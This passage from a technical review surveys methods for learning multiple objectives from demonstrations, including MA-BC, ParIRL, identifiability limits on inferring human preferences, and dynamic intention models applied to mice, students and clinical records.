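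The theorem suggests that Pareto-optimal demonstrators may agree in many states, but it doesn't guarantee this because it sets no limit on *k*, and two demonstrators from opposite ends of the front may be many edges apart. How much they agree depends on the task.

### Splitting the disagreements and pooling the rest

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use whatever agreement there is in a method called Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC). It needs to know who made each recording, and it has three steps:

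1. List every state in which two demonstrators took different actions.
2. Pool the recordings from all the other states.
3. For each demonstrator, clone a policy from that person's own recordings plus the pool.

If a roundabout appears only in the thrifty driver's recordings, the hurried driver's policy copies the thrifty driver there. At a junction where the two drivers turned different ways, each policy uses only its own driver's choices.

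How much data does this save? Suppose the demonstrators always take the same action in a given state. Let *n*ₛ be the number of states in which they all agree and *n*_d the number in which they don't. There are *N* recorded state-action pairs in total, of which *N*ᵢ come from demonstrator *i*. Averaged over the random choice of data, no policy can beat demonstrator *i*'s learned policy by more than ε*ᵢ* on every objective, where

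$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{1}{e(1-\gamma)^2}\left(C_i\,\frac{n_s}{N}+\frac{n_d}{N_i}\right)$$

*Cᵢ* measures overlap. It is the largest ratio, across shared states, of how often demonstrator *i* visits a state to how often that state appears in the pooled data.

The table shows how many state-action pairs each demonstrator must supply to bring the bound down to 1. It assumes 1,000 states with 20 disagreements, a discount factor of 0.9, and demonstrators who visit the shared states equally often, so that *C* = 1. The largest possible total is 10.

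| Method | Demonstrators | Pairs needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning each person separately | any number | 36,800 |
| MA-BC | 2 | 18,800 |
| MA-BC | 10 | 4,300 |
| MA-BC | 100 | 1,100 |

With two demonstrators, the saving is only about half, because the pool is only twice the size of one person's data. The small number of disagreements starts to matter with many demonstrators. But 100 people would probably disagree in more than 20 states, and if even one person acts differently in a state, that state is removed from everyone's pool.

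The saving also depends on overlap between the states that demonstrators visit. If a demonstrator visits a shared state that nobody else reaches, *Cᵢ* rises to *N*/*Nᵢ* and the bound is no better than for separate cloning. Two commuters from opposite sides of a city might agree about every road, but neither one's recordings cover the other's half of the city. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns a policy for each demonstrator from recordings alone can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

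The experiments compared MA-BC with pooled and separate cloning on three grid tasks, using two experts at opposite extremes and repeating each experiment 100 times. Pooled cloning never reached the Pareto front, however much data it had. Separate cloning did, but MA-BC needed less data to reach it. MA-BC's advantage grew when the experts started from random places, because their paths then crossed more often.

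With very little data, MA-BC can pool demonstrations from experts who would act differently. Given five Deep Sea Treasure trajectories from each expert, it copied the treasure-seeker's actions into the time-saver's policy in four cells where those actions led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 trajectories from each, the time-saver had visited three of those cells, which revealed the disagreement and corrected the policy there. An error can therefore last only in places that the demonstrator rarely visits, where it does little harm unless the task changes.

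In continuous tasks, two demonstrators almost never visit exactly the same state, so the researchers pooled recordings from nearby states if the actions were similar enough. In a simulated drone task with one fast expert and one economical one, counting more distant states as "nearby" helped when data were scarce and hurt when they were plentiful. This version has no guarantee, and the researchers set the allowed difference between actions using the experts' true controllers, which a learner wouldn't have.

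Another version works without labels. It links two actions if they occur in the same trajectory at states where demonstrators disagree, and treats each connected set of actions as one person's. With 20 such states and a 1% chance that a sample links any given pair of them, the bound on the probability of failing to connect someone's actions is 0.93 after 300 samples and 0.0008 after 1,000. This method is much simpler than sorting trajectories by reward, but it is fragile. With three or more demonstrators, everyone must act differently at every state where any of them disagree, and a single wrong turn by the hurried driver could cause the method to treat both drivers as the same person.

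MA-BC recovers policies but not objectives. It can work without them because a close copy of a Pareto-optimal demonstrator loses little on any objective, whatever the objectives are. But it gives the car maker only as many trade-offs as there are demonstrators. Someone who knew the rewards could move along the Pareto front by changing the policy in one state at a time and checking that each new policy was still Pareto-optimal. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that an imitator can't make that check without the rewards.

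### Inferring rewards between two demonstrators

*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) presents ParIRL, a method that fills in the Pareto front by inferring rewards that lie between those of two experts. It starts with recordings of the experts, each of whom favours a different objective. The learner is given no reward, but it can try out policies in the environment or a simulator.

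"Between" only makes sense with a way to measure the distance between two rewards. ParIRL uses the EPIC distance (short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues designed in 2020 to ignore differences of shaping and scale. It first puts each reward in a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here *S* and *S′* are random states and *A* is a random action. If you add a shaping term γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward, the expectation changes by exactly the opposite amount, so the standard form stays the same. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over random transitions:

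$$d(r,r')=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. For a single choice between the city route, the motorway and the country road, the hurried driver's reward (a ratio of 5 to 1) and the thrifty driver's (1 to 1) are 0.99 apart, because they rank the three routes in opposite orders. A reward with a ratio of 8 to 3 is 0.59 from the hurried driver's and 0.71 from the thrifty driver's.

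ParIRL works inwards from both ends:

1. Run adversarial IRL on each expert's recordings, which gives two rewards and two policies.
2. Record new trajectories from both policies.
3. Starting from each of the two rewards in turn, learn a new reward and policy by adversarial IRL on both sets of new trajectories, with a penalty that keeps the new reward at chosen distances from the old ones.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new pair.

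If *r̃*₁ and *r̃*₂ are the old rewards, *r̃* the new one and β the strength of the penalty, the penalty is

$$\beta\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(\epsilon_j-d(\tilde r,\tilde r_j)\big)^2,\qquad \epsilon_1+\epsilon_2=d(\tilde r_1,\tilde r_2)$$

Suppose the old rewards are 0.5 apart. One new reward might have target distances of 0.05 from *r̃*₁ and 0.45 from *r̃*₂, and the other 0.45 from *r̃*₁ and 0.05 from *r̃*₂. The next round then starts with a pair about 0.4 apart. Kim and colleagues used 6 or 11 rounds in most tasks.

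No reward strictly between the two old rewards can match both target distances exactly. EPIC distance is like the straight-line distance through the Earth between two cities. Stopping at a third city on the surface always makes the total longer, just as 0.59 and 0.71 add up to more than 0.99. The learner can get closest with a reward on the arc between the two old ones. Apart from shaping and scale, every reward on that arc is a weighted sum of those two.

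A simpler alternative is to take weighted sums of the two learned rewards and train a policy on each sum. MORAL combines its rewards this way, but Kim and colleagues don't report a comparison with it. ParIRL may still have an advantage because it relearns the reward as the policies move into new situations, while MORAL's rewards stay fixed.

Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the return that a policy loses compared with the best possible one. If the true reward *r_w* is a weighted sum of the two demonstrators' rewards, the best policy for the learned reward *r̃* has

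$$\text{regret}\;\le\;32K\,\|r_w\|\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{2}w_i\,d(\tilde r,\tilde r_i)+\frac{L}{K}\Delta\Big),\qquad K=\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma},\quad \alpha\ge2$$

Here *L* limits how sharply the rewards can change, and Δ measures how much the policy's behaviour differs from the data used to compute the distances. The bound is far too loose to guarantee anything in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, 32*K* is at least 6,400, while a policy that earned one point at every step would collect only 100 in total.

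Minimising the weighted sum of distances also favours the wrong answer. When two uncorrelated rewards are equal in size and a user weights them equally, the sum is 0.38 if the learner finds exactly the right mixture, but only 0.35 if it copies one of the demonstrators. This may be why Kim and colleagues found training unstable when they penalised the sum directly. On a simulated running robot, that version scored 4.34 on their main measure, against 4.97 with target distances.

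In the last stage, Kim and colleagues combine all the policies into one by training a diffusion model to imitate whichever policy the user's preference setting selects. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action is left. Settings between those of the original policies produce intermediate behaviour. Kim and colleagues assign the settings by spacing the policies evenly in order, so a setting of 0.3 doesn't mean that speed has 30% of the weight. In MOIQ, Yang and colleagues instead use the weights that demonstrators state, so a requested weight has a definite meaning.

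### Measuring a range of policies

Hypervolume is a single score for a whole set of policies. It is measured from a reference point that is worse than every policy on every objective. Each policy dominates the box with opposite corners at the reference point and the policy's return vector. The hypervolume is the total volume that these boxes cover, counting overlaps once.

With a reference point of (−2.3, −2.3), the city route covers a rectangle of 0.5 by 0.3 and the motorway covers one of 0.2 by 1.1. The areas are 0.15 and 0.22 and the overlap is 0.06, so the hypervolume is 0.31. Adding the country road raises it to 0.38, a gain of 23%. If the reference point were (−3, −3), the same road would raise the hypervolume from 1.92 to 1.99, a gain of 4%. Percentage differences in hypervolume therefore depend partly on where the researchers put the reference point.

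Kim and colleagues tested ParIRL on a simple simulated car and several simulated robots. The tasks trade off speed against energy use, except for AntXY, which trades off speeds in two directions, and a second car task, which trades off speeds in three. The demonstrators were programs trained on the true rewards. For comparison, the researchers ran adversarial IRL many times on the demonstrators' recordings, mixed in different proportions. They also included a multi-objective method that had access to the true rewards. The table shows hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a row.

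| Task | True rewards | Adversarial IRL | ParIRL without diffusion | ParIRL with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6.06 | 5.01 | 5.37 | 5.89 |
| Swimmer | 5.60 | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.96 |
| Cheetah | 5.09 | 4.25 | 4.97 | 5.27 |
| Ant | 6.30 | 4.08 | 4.71 | 4.99 |
| AntXY | 6.78 | 4.49 | 5.37 | 5.61 |
| Car, three objectives | 2.89 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 2.79 |

Over the five tasks with two objectives, the full ParIRL method's hypervolume was on average 9.8% below that of the method with the true rewards, ranging from 21% below on Ant to 4% above on Cheetah. Adversarial IRL's was 26.9% below on average. The comparison is slightly biased toward ParIRL, because only ParIRL had a last stage that trained a diffusion model on its policies. Without that stage, ParIRL's average gap is 15.7%, so inferring the in-between rewards accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement over adversarial IRL.

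With three objectives and three demonstrators, inferring the in-between rewards didn't help. ParIRL scored 1.87 and adversarial IRL scored 1.88, so the whole improvement came from the diffusion model. Part of that improvement may just be better coverage, since a model that accepts any setting can fill gaps in the front, which raises hypervolume.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the EPIC distance with the plain squared difference between rewards, the hypervolume fell from 4.97 to 3.37 on Cheetah and from 5.37 to 2.28 on AntXY. Skipping the gradual rounds and going straight to the in-between rewards also lowered it, to 4.17 on Cheetah and 4.10 on AntXY. The rounds also save time because each starts from the previous reward and policy. ParIRL needed 13% to 25% as many training steps as the other IRL methods.

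The driving test used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. One demonstrator drove slowly and stayed in its lane ("comfort"), while the other drove fast and overtook ("sport"). Both were the simulator's built-in driver with different top speeds. ParIRL produced drivers in between, including one that kept a moderate speed and changed lanes once. As the settings moved towards sport, lane changes rose from none to two. The test shows that the method can run on camera images and lidar, but Kim and colleagues give no hypervolume or crash figures for this test.

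### Later comparisons

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues cite ParIRL as an example of learning from each expert separately, which wastes data. That is true of its first round, but every later round uses trajectories from both sides. Their experiments compare MA-BC only with pooled and separate cloning, so they don't show how it would perform against ParIRL.

Reaching new trade-offs is easier when the data include the rewards. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) start from a benchmark of 1.8 million demonstrations, each labelled with its preference weights and a reward for every objective. They removed 30% of the data so that preferences were missing from either the middle or the ends of the range. Their model, FP2, then had to act on the missing preferences. Its hypervolume was usually a little higher than that of the best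 earlier method, with a median gain of about 1% over 36 comparisons. The gains were largest where there was most to fill in. On a hopping robot with three objectives and the ends of the range missing, the hypervolume rose from 3.15 to 3.81.

FP2 also shows that hypervolume can rise even as the policies become much less reliable at delivering the trade-off requested. On a hopper with two objectives, an extra round of training on the best trajectories raised the hypervolume from 2.01 to 2.08. But a score for whether the robot delivered the requested trade-off fell from 0.92 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means that the result was at right angles to the one intended.

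Even with a reliable dial, a small turn can change behaviour more than expected. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) built a version of Deep Sea Treasure with treasures on both sides of the map, so that neighbouring policies on the front may head in opposite directions. The direction could matter if, for example, the submarine were a naval vessel and one side were another country's waters. The return vectors don't show the difference, because neither treasure nor time depends on the side. The researchers propose encoding recorded trajectories from each policy and flagging pairs of policies that have similar returns but very different behaviour. A car maker could use such a check to find where a small turn from comfort to sport suddenly makes the car overtake.

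### When inferring rewards is worth the cost

MA-BC needs only recorded demonstrations, and its grid experiments took almost no time on a desktop computer. ParIRL also needs an environment to practise in, and its first round took up to three million steps on the simulated robots. If the demonstrators already cover the trade-offs that people want, imitation needs less computation and has a much more useful guarantee.

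The case for inferring rewards depends on how much better the missing compromises are. For a commuter who weights time and fuel 3 to 1, the country road scores −7.35, the city route −7.40 and the motorway −7.50. The city route, the better of the two demonstrated, is only 0.05 worse than the country road. In the example with three actions, someone who weights both objectives equally gets ½ per step by copying either demonstrator but 5/6 from the action that neither takes, so copying a demonstrator loses 40% of the possible return. Recordings of the two extremes don't show which case applies. Trying a few compromises in a simulator and asking people to compare them with the demonstrations would be an easy way to find out.

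The usual reason for inferring rewards applies here too: a cloned policy is no guide to a new road.

### What an undemonstrated trade-off assumes

Mixing two demonstrators' rewards can only produce preferences that lie between theirs. If one driver weights time against fuel at 5 to 1 and the other at 1 to 1, no mixture with positive weights reaches 8 to 1. ParIRL therefore covers most of the front only if each demonstrator cares almost entirely about one objective. It also assumes that people combine objectives by a weighted sum, so it doesn't help the doctor who prefers the balanced treatment.

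The learned rewards must also be right about options that neither demonstrator takes. Suppose the country road was open all along, but neither driver used it. A reward of 1 for the city route and 0 for everything else fits every recorded trip by the hurried driver, and a reward of 1 for the motorway and 0 for everything else fits every recorded trip by the thrifty one. Under any mixture of these two rewards, the country road scores 0 and is never the best choice, so the car maker would miss the compromise it is looking for.

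The learner can recover the country road if the drivers sometimes take their second-best route, because the recordings then show that both find it tolerable. It can also do so if the reward depends on measurements such as speed and acceleration, because it can then judge an unfamiliar action by its resemblance to familiar ones. This second condition probably explains much of ParIRL's success, since nearly all its test tasks reward speed and low effort, which vary smoothly from one expert to the other. Route choice may be harder, because the learner can't infer fuel use from a road's name.

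Finally, mixing the demonstrators' rewards is not the same as mixing the objectives behind them. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study people who care about each other's outcomes as well as their own. In a group of *n*, person *i* acts on the reward

$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k$$

where *r*ᵢ is what the person wants for themselves and λᵢ is their altruism, which is negative for someone who likes to see others do badly. Suppose two rivals both have λ = −2. Their rewards are *r*₁ − 2*r*₂ and *r*₂ − 2*r*₁, which add up to −(*r*₁ + *r*₂). A robot that tried to serve both people by maximising the sum of their learned rewards would make them both as badly off as possible. Villin and Dimitrakakis report this kind of reversal in their experiments: without separating altruism from personal rewards, training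 an agent to cooperate could make it adversarial.

Their remedy is to watch each person in more than one group. New partners change what a person's actions lead to, much as a new environment would, which narrows down the rewards that could explain the person's behaviour. If every person appears in two groups that differ enough, their personal rewards can be identified up to a constant. The learner can then produce behaviour at levels of altruism that nobody demonstrated. The theory assumes that people know what the others want and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

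ParIRL has no such step, so whatever its demonstrators have in common also appears in every policy between theirs. If the comfort driver and the sport driver both leave cyclists too little room, every policy between the two will as well.

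## Mistakes and changing priorities in human demonstrations

Drivers who leave cyclists too little room may not care about cyclists, or they may misjudge the gap. The recordings look the same either way, but only the drivers who misjudge would want a robot to drive differently. Allowing for several objectives makes mistakes harder to tell apart from preferences, because any odd choice could be a mistake or a sign of another objective.

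### Two goals or one careless driver

Suppose a log contains ten trips, each with four junctions where the driver can take a faster road or a more economical one. On five trips the driver takes the faster road at every junction, and on the other five the more economical road at every junction. One model of this log is a single indifferent driver who picks at random each time, which gives every trip a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Another is a driver who sets out with one of two equally likely intentions and sticks to it, which gives every trip a probability of 1/2. Over ten trips, the data favour the second model by a factor of

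$$\left(\frac{1/2}{1/16}\right)^{10}=8^{10}\approx 1.07\text{ billion}$$

With only one junction per trip, both probabilities would be 1/2 and this advantage would vanish.

Real drivers make mistakes, so the second model has to allow for them. Suppose the driver takes the wrong road at 10% of junctions. A trip on only fast roads then has a probability of 0.33, about five times its probability with the random driver. But a trip with three fast roads and one economical one has a probability of 0.037, which is less than the 1/16 it has with the random driver, so it counts as evidence for the random driver.

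This assumes that mistakes at different junctions are independent. Suppose the driver only wants to save fuel, but on half the days the satnav is still set to "fastest". On those days all four turns are mistakes, and the log looks the same as one from a driver with two goals. Consistency within a trip is therefore good evidence against random slips, but not against a mistake with a lasting cause.

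### The usual model of mistakes

Most IRL methods describe mistakes with the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*, the demonstrator takes it with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

The number β measures the demonstrator's reliability. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the demonstrator gets closer to always choosing the best option. When two options differ in reward by one point, the demonstrator picks the worse one 27% of the time at β = 1 and 5% of the time at β = 3.

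The size of the learned weights reflects how reliably a driver acts on their priorities. A careful driver might have weights of 2 on time and 1 on fuel, while a more careless driver with the same priorities might have weights of 0.5 and 0.25. A method that groups drivers by how well a reward predicts their choices may separate these two, although they want the same thing.

The model also assumes that serious mistakes are rare, but human biases can make them common. Suppose a commuter weighs time and fuel equally but believes the motorway takes 2.7 units of time when it takes 2.1. The city route then seems better, scoring −3.8 against −3.9, so the commuter takes it every morning. Noise could explain an occasional trip through the city, but not one every day. The learner therefore infers that the commuter gives time more than 8/3 times the weight of fuel, and it becomes more confident with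 each trip.

### Separating goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a better formula for noise would not solve the problem. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). Any reward at all can fit that policy if the planner is chosen to match. Three simple pairs always work:

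| Reward | Planner | What a helper should do for the city commuter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the best immediate action | Take the city route |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the worst immediate action | Avoid the city route |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and produces π | Anything |

Watching the person drive on new roads can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity about rewards, but it doesn't help here, because each pair reproduces everything the person does in every situation.

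Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the three pairs in the table require almost nothing more. A sensible account must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are, so it is probably longer. In one experiment, an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for chocolate more than how much they would pay for wine, and a full account of their biases would have to include that difference. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner in the sensible account also gives another account of the same behaviour, of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything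 and plans backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about the three pairs and the reversed twin, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

One objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is that program length depends on the language, and in some language the sensible account is the shortest. They accept this, but restrict their claim to languages that can express basic operations, such as finding a maximum, in a few lines. A more natural objection is that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people can do so only because they share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone.

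Asking the commuter doesn't fully avoid the argument either, because an answer is also behaviour, and the learner has to assume that it is sincere and well informed. Most of us would readily assume that about a commuter who says "I thought the motorway was slower." IRL is still possible under the theorem with modest assumptions of this kind, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, with enough data, will suffice. How safe that is depends on what happens when an assumption is slightly wrong.

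### When the assumption is wrong

Skalse and Abate, who also proved when one reward can represent several objectives, studied this question in 2022. They showed, among other results, that if a learner fits the Boltzmann model to someone who doesn't follow it, the best actions under the inferred reward are still correct as long as the person takes the truly best action most often in every state. The exact pattern of mistakes doesn't matter if this condition holds. The misinformed commuter fails it because their most frequent choice is wrong.

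Ranking all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones, requires the much stronger assumption that the person follows the Boltzmann formula, although the learner needn't know β. A learner needs this full ranking to find good compromises between objectives.

A wrong discount factor removes even the weaker guarantee. Suppose the learner assumes no discounting, and its reward includes a shaping bonus of 100 for reaching a bridge and a penalty of 100 for leaving it. Without discounting, these cancel. If the driver discounts each step by 1%, a penalty one step later counts as only 99, so someone who plans with this reward and the true discount factor will overvalue the bridge by one point. The bonus and its matching penalty can be any size, so a tiny error in the discount factor can distort the bridge's value by any amount.

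Kim and colleagues, who infer rewards from several imperfect demonstrators, replace the formula for mistakes with a limit on each demonstrator's loss. Let *w* be the commuter's weight on time and 1 − *w* the weight on fuel. Taking the city route instead of the motorway loses 0.8 − 1.1*w*, so a limit of ε implies

$$w\ge\frac{0.8-\varepsilon}{1.1}$$

A learner that allows no error infers that *w* is at least 0.73. If it allows a loss of 0.25 per trip, the bound falls to 0.5, which is the misinformed commuter's true weight. Allowing a loss of only 0.1 would give a bound of 0.64 and wrongly rule that weight out, while allowing 0.8 would not rule out any weight.

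The limits are a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since trips alone can't reveal how far someone falls short. But they are easier to state than a full theory of a person's biases, and they can protect against a failure of the usual methods. Kim and colleagues prove that the worst error left by their method is at most

$$\min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\big(\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon\big)$$

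where *d** records how often the best policy takes each action in each state, and *d* and ε are the same record and the error limit for any mixture of the demonstrators. They then construct examples in which this bound is as close to zero as you like, but maximum-entropy IRL still makes an error of a fixed size, even when it has a separate β for each demonstrator. So does a method that learns from rankings of the demonstrators. Methods that maximise the probability of the data tend to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

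### Priorities that change along the way

A driver may also change priorities halfway through a trip, for example after finding out that the meeting they were hurrying to has been cancelled. A learner that assumes fixed weights would treat the turns before or after the change as mistakes.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the weights change over time. Their reward at time *t* is

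$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s),\qquad \alpha_{k,t}=\alpha_{k,t-1}+\text{a small random change}$$

Each *uₖ* is a "goal map", which assigns a reward to every place and represents one objective, and α is its weight. The method alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights. Assuming that the weights change slowly keeps the method from explaining every odd turn as a sudden change in priorities.

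They applied it to recordings of two groups of ten mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points for seven hours. One group was thirsty and had a water port at one end point, while the other was not thirsty and had no access to the port. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map centred on the water and another on the way home. The water had the higher reward at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other group, it found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many places in the maze but penalised staying at home. Both models predicted held-out trajectories far better than maximum-entropy IRL with a fixed reward.

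The combined reward is more trustworthy than the individual maps because, as with other shared objectives, rotating the maps and their weights together does not change the fit. Other splits therefore fit the data as well as "water" and "home" do.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) assumes instead that an animal has one intention at a time and switches abruptly, with a probability that depends only on the current intention. The method uses expectation-maximisation to estimate the intention at every step, and fits a reward for each intention to the steps that probably belong to it. On the same labyrinth recordings, it predicted held-out behaviour better than dynamic IRL for both groups of mice. The thirsty mice had a "thirsty" and a "tired" intention, and the others had an "exploring" and a "tired" one.

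Zhu and colleagues conclude that intentions probably change in steps. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the two methods differ in other ways. In a simulated test, their method already did better when both methods used only one intention, which they attribute to a better way of solving for the reward. Dynamic IRL also gives every trajectory the same weights at the same second. If one mouse turned abruptly for home after four seconds and another after eight, their average would look like a gradual change. Ashwood and colleagues therefore had to select about 200 similar trajectories per group, a requirement that Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*.

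A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how hard it is to say what counts as a mistake. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing well, the water moved to the other spout. The best strategy is to stay after a success and switch after a failure. The method divided the 64 sessions into three intentions:

| Intention | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
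|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stay after success, switch after failure | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stay after success, choose at random after failure | 64% |
| Exploration | Switch whatever happened | 56% |

If the mice want only water, the last two rows describe mistakes. If they also want to know whether the water has moved, switching after a success is a sensible way to find out. "Disengaged" could be a goal, such as saving effort, or a lapse of attention. All three count as intentions in the model because it has no other category for mistakes that come in runs. The number of intentions was also partly a choice, because a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters supported both two and three, and the researchers picked three as more biologically meaningful.

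Ke and colleagues also account for recent history. A mouse that has just drunk is likely to look for something else, and one that has been away from the water for a while may be thirsty again. In their model, the chance of switching goals depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on the last few places it visited. They report that this model describes two sets of animal recordings better than models without history. Some behaviour that looks like a mistake or a change of mind may therefore follow a stable rule that depends on the past.

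### Students choosing how to learn

People are harder to study than simulated demonstrators because nobody knows their true rewards, and their mistakes don't follow the formula the learner assumes. Some of the most detailed work on real human choices comes from an online probability course. In *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2024) suspected that some students want to learn as much as possible while others want to finish quickly. Students could solve each problem alone, work through it with the tutoring program or read a worked solution.

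The researchers started with 128 students from two semesters. They kept the 53 who had moved up at least one third of the class between the tests before and after the course, or had stayed in the top third. Expectation-maximisation then sorted these students into groups and fitted a policy to each, using 142 measurements of what the student had done so far. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, reports how often the models predicted students' choices correctly:

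| Model | Both semesters mixed | Trained on 24 students, tested on 29 a year later |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| Separate policies for groups | 79.5% | 74.5% |

So students do seem to differ in ways that carry over to a new class, but it is less clear that they differ in their goals. The method groups students by policy and never computes a reward, so a group may share a habit or a misunderstanding rather than a goal. With both semesters mixed, the four groups had 25, 13, 11 and 4 students, and they did not differ significantly in test scores, learning gains or time spent. A difference in time would have been good evidence that some students wanted to finish quickly. Assigning a new student to a group also uses that student's choices. If the same choices are then used to test the policy, some of the improvement comes from having picked the policy that fits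 them best.

Islam also compared the students' choices with those of two policies trained on records in which the tutoring program had made the decisions. One policy was trained only to improve learning and matched 38% of the students' choices. The other was also trained to save time and matched 30%. Islam takes this as a sign that the students cared more about learning than about time, but the evidence is weak because both figures are close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Even students who learned a lot chose differently from the learning-only policy most of the time. They may have been making mistakes or pursuing other goals, or the policy may have been wrong.

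A later study followed 221 students over four semesters and kept 89 of them for analysis. Its method, THEMES, lets a student's strategy change during the course. It divides each record into stretches with similar circumstances, groups the stretches by policy, and uses a reward learned from these groups to improve the division. On later semesters, it predicted 76.3% of choices correctly, compared with 70.5% for one fixed policy per student group and 65.6% for a single policy for everyone. Dividing the records without grouping the stretches by policy did not help, as it predicted only 63.8% correctly.

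Islam illustrates the result with two students. One stayed in the same kind of stretch throughout, while the other moved between several kinds, which Islam interprets as shifting intentions. But the measurements that define the stretches include progress, time and recent performance, so a student who gets stuck and asks for help may move to a different kind of stretch while pursuing the same goal.

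Selecting successful students avoids the problem of mistakes by assuming that people who learned a lot made good choices. Islam's next method, HALIDE, also uses weaker students' records, with test scores providing information about mistakes that the choices alone lack. Adding these records and weighting all students equally made predictions worse, but giving more weight to students with larger learning gains improved predictions.

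Islam tested a learned policy in a class of 104 students. The policy, learned from 244 students' own decisions, let students choose but overrode them when their choices differed from its own. Students using it scored significantly higher on the final test than students whose tutor followed no adaptive policy. After adjusting for first-test scores, they also did better than students using a reinforcement-learning policy trained on 2,716 students, which overrode students more than twice as often. This is good evidence that demonstrations can produce useful teaching. It doesn't test whether the learning method had identified different goals, because the policy came from the version with a single reward. That version treats every difference from its own choice as a mistake, so it would also override a student who understood the options and just wanted to finish early.

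### Clinical records and driving

Islam applied the same methods to hospital records to predict the treatments that clinicians gave to prevent septic shock. The table shows AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Records | One policy | Groups | Changing strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, later semesters | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.879 |
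| MIMIC-III hospital data | 0.635 | 0.779 | 0.935 |
| CCHS hospital data | 0.553 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Mayo Clinic data | 0.640 | 0.597 | 0.645 |

The gains are large in MIMIC-III and small or absent in the Mayo Clinic data. Islam suggests that the larger dataset gives the method more variety to learn from. Another possibility is that clinicians act on things the records omit, such as how a patient looks. Two clinicians with the same goals would then treat patients with identical records differently, and the learner could wrongly infer that the clinicians have different priorities.

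Studies of human driving have mostly avoided the problem of mistakes and changing priorities. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single reward function to all their taxi drivers. In the simulator experiments by Abbeel and Ng and by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, a person acted out styles such as "nasty" on request. The researchers therefore knew the intended style, but someone playing a nasty driver is probably much more consistent than a real driver who is late for work.

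### Checking goals against other evidence

A model of habits could also predict new choices well. Stronger evidence comes from changing what the demonstrator wants and checking whether the inferred objectives change too. The labyrinth recordings come close to this test, since the researchers had made one group of mice thirsty and the method found a reward for water only in that group. However, only the thirsty mice had access to the water, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method detected thirst or just visits to the port. Zhang and colleagues' walking study tested this better because the same people walked through the room under different instructions.

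*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) tests its method on simulated demonstrators with known rewards that change over time before applying it to animals. Its formula for recovering the reward is practical only with a limited number of distinct states, so the paper checks rewards in those experiments but not in its recordings of freely moving mice.

Inferred rewards can be compared more directly with brain activity, because dopamine neurons carry signals related to reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from mice exploring an arena without food or water and compared them with simultaneous dopamine recordings. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred reward accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in dopamine. That is encouraging for a method that used only movement data, but a single dopamine trace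 can't show whether curiosity and caution are separate objectives.
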